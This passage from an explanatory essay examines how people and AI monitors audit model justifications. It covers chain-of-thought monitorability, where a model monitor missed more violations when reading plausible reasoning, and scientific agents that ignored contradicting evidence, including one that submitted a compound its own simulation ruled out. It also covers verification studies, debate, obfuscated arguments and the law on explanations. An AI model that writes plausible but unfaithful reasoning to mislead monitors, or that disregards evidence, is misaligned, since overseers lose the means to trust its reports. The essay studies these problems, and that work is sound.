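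Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so these statements don't translate into hint scores. They also rest mainly on private evaluations, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified third parties access to the raw chains and publish faithfulness scores that cover various failures.

Reading a model's chain of thought can make a monitor worse at finding violations, even when the monitor has access to the full chain. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't include the number of records or the reason the monitor did worse.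 One possible reason is that a plausible explanation in the chain led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged. In other tests, the chain revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

### How the scientific agents handled evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues tried to judge the process itself. Besides the 68% of traces in which agents ignored evidence, they report that agents revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Both percentages come from a sample that the paper puts at 626 traces, not from all of the more than 25,000 runs. The procedure had three steps:

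1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the parts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments or final answers.
2. It then linked them. Evidence can "inform" a judgement or "contradict" a hypothesis, for example, and one hypothesis can "update to" another.
3. The researchers looked for set patterns in the resulting diagram. Evidence that led to nothing counted as ignored. A revision counted as driven by refutation if evidence had prompted the change to a new hypothesis.

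| Model | Traces with ignored evidence | Traces with a revision after refutation | Traces with no revision at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and also ignored evidence most often. The counting rules may explain part of its high rate. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files, and a trace counts as ignoring evidence if a single output goes unused. Claude tended to make more tool calls than the others. If an agent left each output unused 5% of the time, 64% of traces with 20 outputs would count as ignoring evidence.

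The annotator was instructed to add a link only where the text supported it, and to leave it out if in doubt. An agent that used a result without saying so would therefore appear to have ignored it. The percentages describe what the agents wrote, and the experiments with hints show that this can differ from what influenced them.

Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. But they were judging labels and links that Claude had proposed, so they could easily have overlooked missing links, which are how ignored evidence shows up. In the paper's appendix, the text reports that Claude and GPT-4o both ignored evidence in 88% of traces and revised after a refutation in 4% and 1% respectively, but the table it cites gives the figures above. A low rate of revision isn't always a fault, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Newer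 models may also behave differently.

Some individual traces are more convincing than the percentages. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester, and got a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, saying that simulations can contain errors. We can't tell from the trace whether that was its real reason, but a chemist doesn't need to know the reason to see the mismatch between the two spectra.

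## Who can audit a justification, and whether separation helps them

Most auditors don't have time to read everything, and many lack part of the knowledge they would need. Even a chemist who can spot a mismatch between two spectra has to reach that line of the trace first. Separating evidence from inference should help with both problems, because it can show auditors which steps matter and let people with different skills share the work. Experiments are needed to find out whether it helps in practice.

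### The cost of checking

Suppose a justification has 40 steps, and one of them contains a flaw that invalidates the conclusion. An auditor who checks ten steps at random has a 25% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, they would have to check 38 steps. With two such flaws, the chance that ten checks find at least one rises only to about 44% (1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39)).

Now suppose the record lists what each step depends on, and the auditor uses it to find that the conclusion depends on only 12 of the 40 steps. The others are background, side results and dead ends, which can't affect the conclusion, so the fatal flaw must be among the 12. Checking ten of them finds it 83% of the time, and checking all 12 always finds it. If seven of the 12 are page references and sums, software can check those, and someone who understands roads only has to check the other five.

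These figures assume that the links are complete and that the auditor recognises every flaw they look at. If the model leaves the flawed step out of the links one time in five, the 83% drops to 67%. If the auditor also recognises only 60% of the flaws they look at, the figure drops to 40%.

Readers can't easily identify the important steps for themselves. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people which step of a model's solution led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across six ways of laying out the solution, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

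Checking takes a lot of work even for people who know the subject. Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* describes a study in which 15 academic researchers thought aloud while using AI tools to explore the literature. Eight of them repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand, and ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks. The study's main concern is junior researchers, who know less and so have less to compare a confident answer with. If the work were split, a junior researcher could check page references while a senior colleague judged how much the sources are worth. Vink and colleagues report that the professionals who saw GroundWork treated that judgement as separate from an item's place in the argument.

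### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. One of its examples is a maze. If the AI says only that there is a way out, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The route works like a certificate that the person can check directly, so it doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI found the answer.

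Most explanations that researchers have tested don't work like this. For example, a program might highlight the words that led it to classify a film review as favourable, but those words may well be full of praise even though the review as a whole is damning.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair clearly did better in five cases, which were the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. The pair also did better in three other cases, but it did so even without explanations, when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results had been published.

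Suppose the maze instead has three exits and the AI says which one is nearest. A route to that exit proves that people can reach it, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect the explanation to help only if it gives the shortest route to each exit. The speed-limit reply has the same kind of gap, because it leaves out the roads that kept the old limit.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answers affects over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Over five experiments, 731 online participants worked on mazes with a simulated AI. In the main experiments, each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one about 80% of the time.

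Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50) but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. People also relied less on wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone.

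On this account, a justification with separate parts is little use if it takes an hour to follow. In the same experiments, people accepted none of the wrong answers when software coloured the route blue from the point where it broke through a wall. However, only 15 people saw this version, and the software already had the location of the AI's error. Software can also highlight an assumption that has no evidence listed beside it, but it can't highlight a false warrant unless somebody has already found it to be false.

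### Trials with language models

Language models' reasons are harder to check than mazes, which have clear rules. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who had finished high school and showed them answers to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Most participants could not solve the questions themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

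| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning makes people accept its answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell which are right. The table only partly supports this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers about as often. Overall, they judged answers as well as people who saw arguments on both sides.

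The two-sided arguments produced the least over-reliance, but the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the difference is about seven answers. The result is still plausible, since the arguments against an answer supply possible defeaters that readers might not think of.

Lim and colleagues tested how layout affects people's ability to find errors. GPT-5 solved the same problems in six formats, and the researchers planted an error in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. With the format they liked best, a plan followed by its execution, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Participants most often named a third format, which divides the problem into smaller ones, as the best for locating errors.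 With it, they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8%. Each participant searched for errors in only one problem, so there were at most 50 of these judgements per format.

Structure did help in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), where people found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with a plain chain of thought. Together, the two studies suggest that a format's design matters more than how much structure it has. They also show that designers can't rely on people's stated preferences to choose a format.

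Explanations can also change how much evidence people read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also received reasons for the verdict, a second received reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third received neither.

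The groups accepted between 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts, and the differences could be due to chance. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Some people may have sensibly used the explanation to save time, but an auditor who does this is trusting the system's summary of the evidence, which may contain the mistake they are looking for.

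### The nearest test of separation

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing separation. The software splits a model's answer, and the scientific papers behind it, into individual claims and pieces of evidence, then matches them. It marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

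The participants, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with an interface whose ordinary citations opened the source text.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
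| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The falls in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that learning a new interface in limited time left people with little energy for editing. People may therefore have had doubts they did not act on.

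The reliance score measures how much of the draft's wording people kept, so it is a poor guide to whether they caught errors. Someone who corrects the only false number in a draft scores close to 1, as if they had accepted almost everything, while someone who rewrites every sentence but keeps the false number gets a low score.

None of these trials isolates the effect of separating evidence from inference. PaperTrail's users also received more information than the other participants, saw warnings about unsupported and omitted claims, and had a more cluttered screen. A proper test would give two groups of auditors the same evidence, steps and assumptions, as continuous prose for one group and with the parts labelled for the other. The researchers would plant faults in the evidence and in the inferences, and leave out some relevant evidence. They would count the faults each group found and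 the sound parts it wrongly rejected, and measure the time it took.

Tests on people are also uncommon in the wider field of explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory identified 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) that had tested their methods on people.

The true share is probably higher. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which involved actual users. Even by that figure, most researchers who propose an explanation method don't test whether it helps users.

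### Reasons that persuade without informing

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but signs of good evidence can also raise trust that a system hasn't earned. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People trusted the answers less when they checked the citations.

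Citations can still be useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers, but adds that junk sources or broken links presumably would not. An auditor with only a minute would do better to open one citation than to count them.

The layout of an argument may have a similar effect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier work in which advice divided into Toulmin's parts strengthened people's trust in particular ways. That is good if the advice is sound, but a system can supply a warrant, backing and rebuttal for a bad claim as easily as for a good one, and a councillor may take the completed form as a sign that somebody has checked the argument.

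In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Higher trust in the model was associated with finding fewer of them, although this doesn't show which caused which. People seldom noticed when a step was missing. The paper suggests they may have filled the gap themselves, as listeners do when a speaker leaves a premise unstated. A form with a space for the warrant might help, because an empty space is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

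Plausible reasoning may mislead machines too. Exame reported that, in a UK AI Security Institute simulation, a model auditor missed more violations when it was also given the full reasoning.

### Debate and hidden flaws

A persuasive justification is less dangerous if someone equally capable is looking for its faults. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may know much less than either of them.

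Suppose one model uses a ten-step argument to defend the claim that the lower speed limit prevented crashes. The other model challenges the step it thinks is weakest. The defender splits that step into ten smaller ones, the challenger picks one, and the defender splits it again. The challenger's third choice narrows the dispute to one of 1,000 small steps, such as whether a traffic counter was working in June, and the judge checks only that step. An auditor who checked ten of the 1,000 at random would find a single flaw 1% of the time. Debate does better because the challenger has a reason to find the flaw and show it to the judge.

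Separating the evidence makes some of these disputes easy to settle. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Software marked the quotations that came from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The judges still had to decide what the quotations meant, but they didn't have to check whether the models had invented them.

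The main objection is that a flaw may be too well hidden for the challenger to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is only 37%. The challenger can correctly say that the argument probably contains an error without knowing where it is. Whichever step the challenger picks, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong and may side with the defender. The defender may not know where the error is either, in which case even a truthful defender couldn't help.

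Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a version of debate for this problem. One model breaks the claim into parts, the other estimates how probable each part is, and the first then challenges one of those estimates. The challenger no longer has to locate the exact error. But the method's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The argument with 1,000 steps fails this condition, since lowering each step from 99.9% to 99.8% would cut the chance that all are sound from 37% to 14%. A council could test any long justification the same way by asking how much the conclusion would change if every step were slightly less certain.

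### What the law requires

People affected by a decision sometimes have a legal right to reasons, but the rules differ on what those reasons must contain. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It doesn't require the organisation to list its evidence and its inferences separately.

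EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

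The words "actually applied" mean that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the system produced the score, as well as any justification the company offers. A company would not satisfy the ruling if it wrote sound reasons for the refusal afterwards without finding out how the system had produced the score. An auditor would have to test whether the account is faithful to what the system did, which is much harder than checking whether the reasons are good.

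US medical law comes closer to requiring an auditable justification. Since 2016, it has exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A program that showed the patient's test results, the guideline it had used, and any missing information would give the clinician much of what they need to review a recommendation. MYCIN's answers to WHY provided some of this information.

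Under the FDA's condition, the software must make review possible, but the law doesn't require clinicians to carry it out each time. The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that many won't, even when the evidence is one click away.
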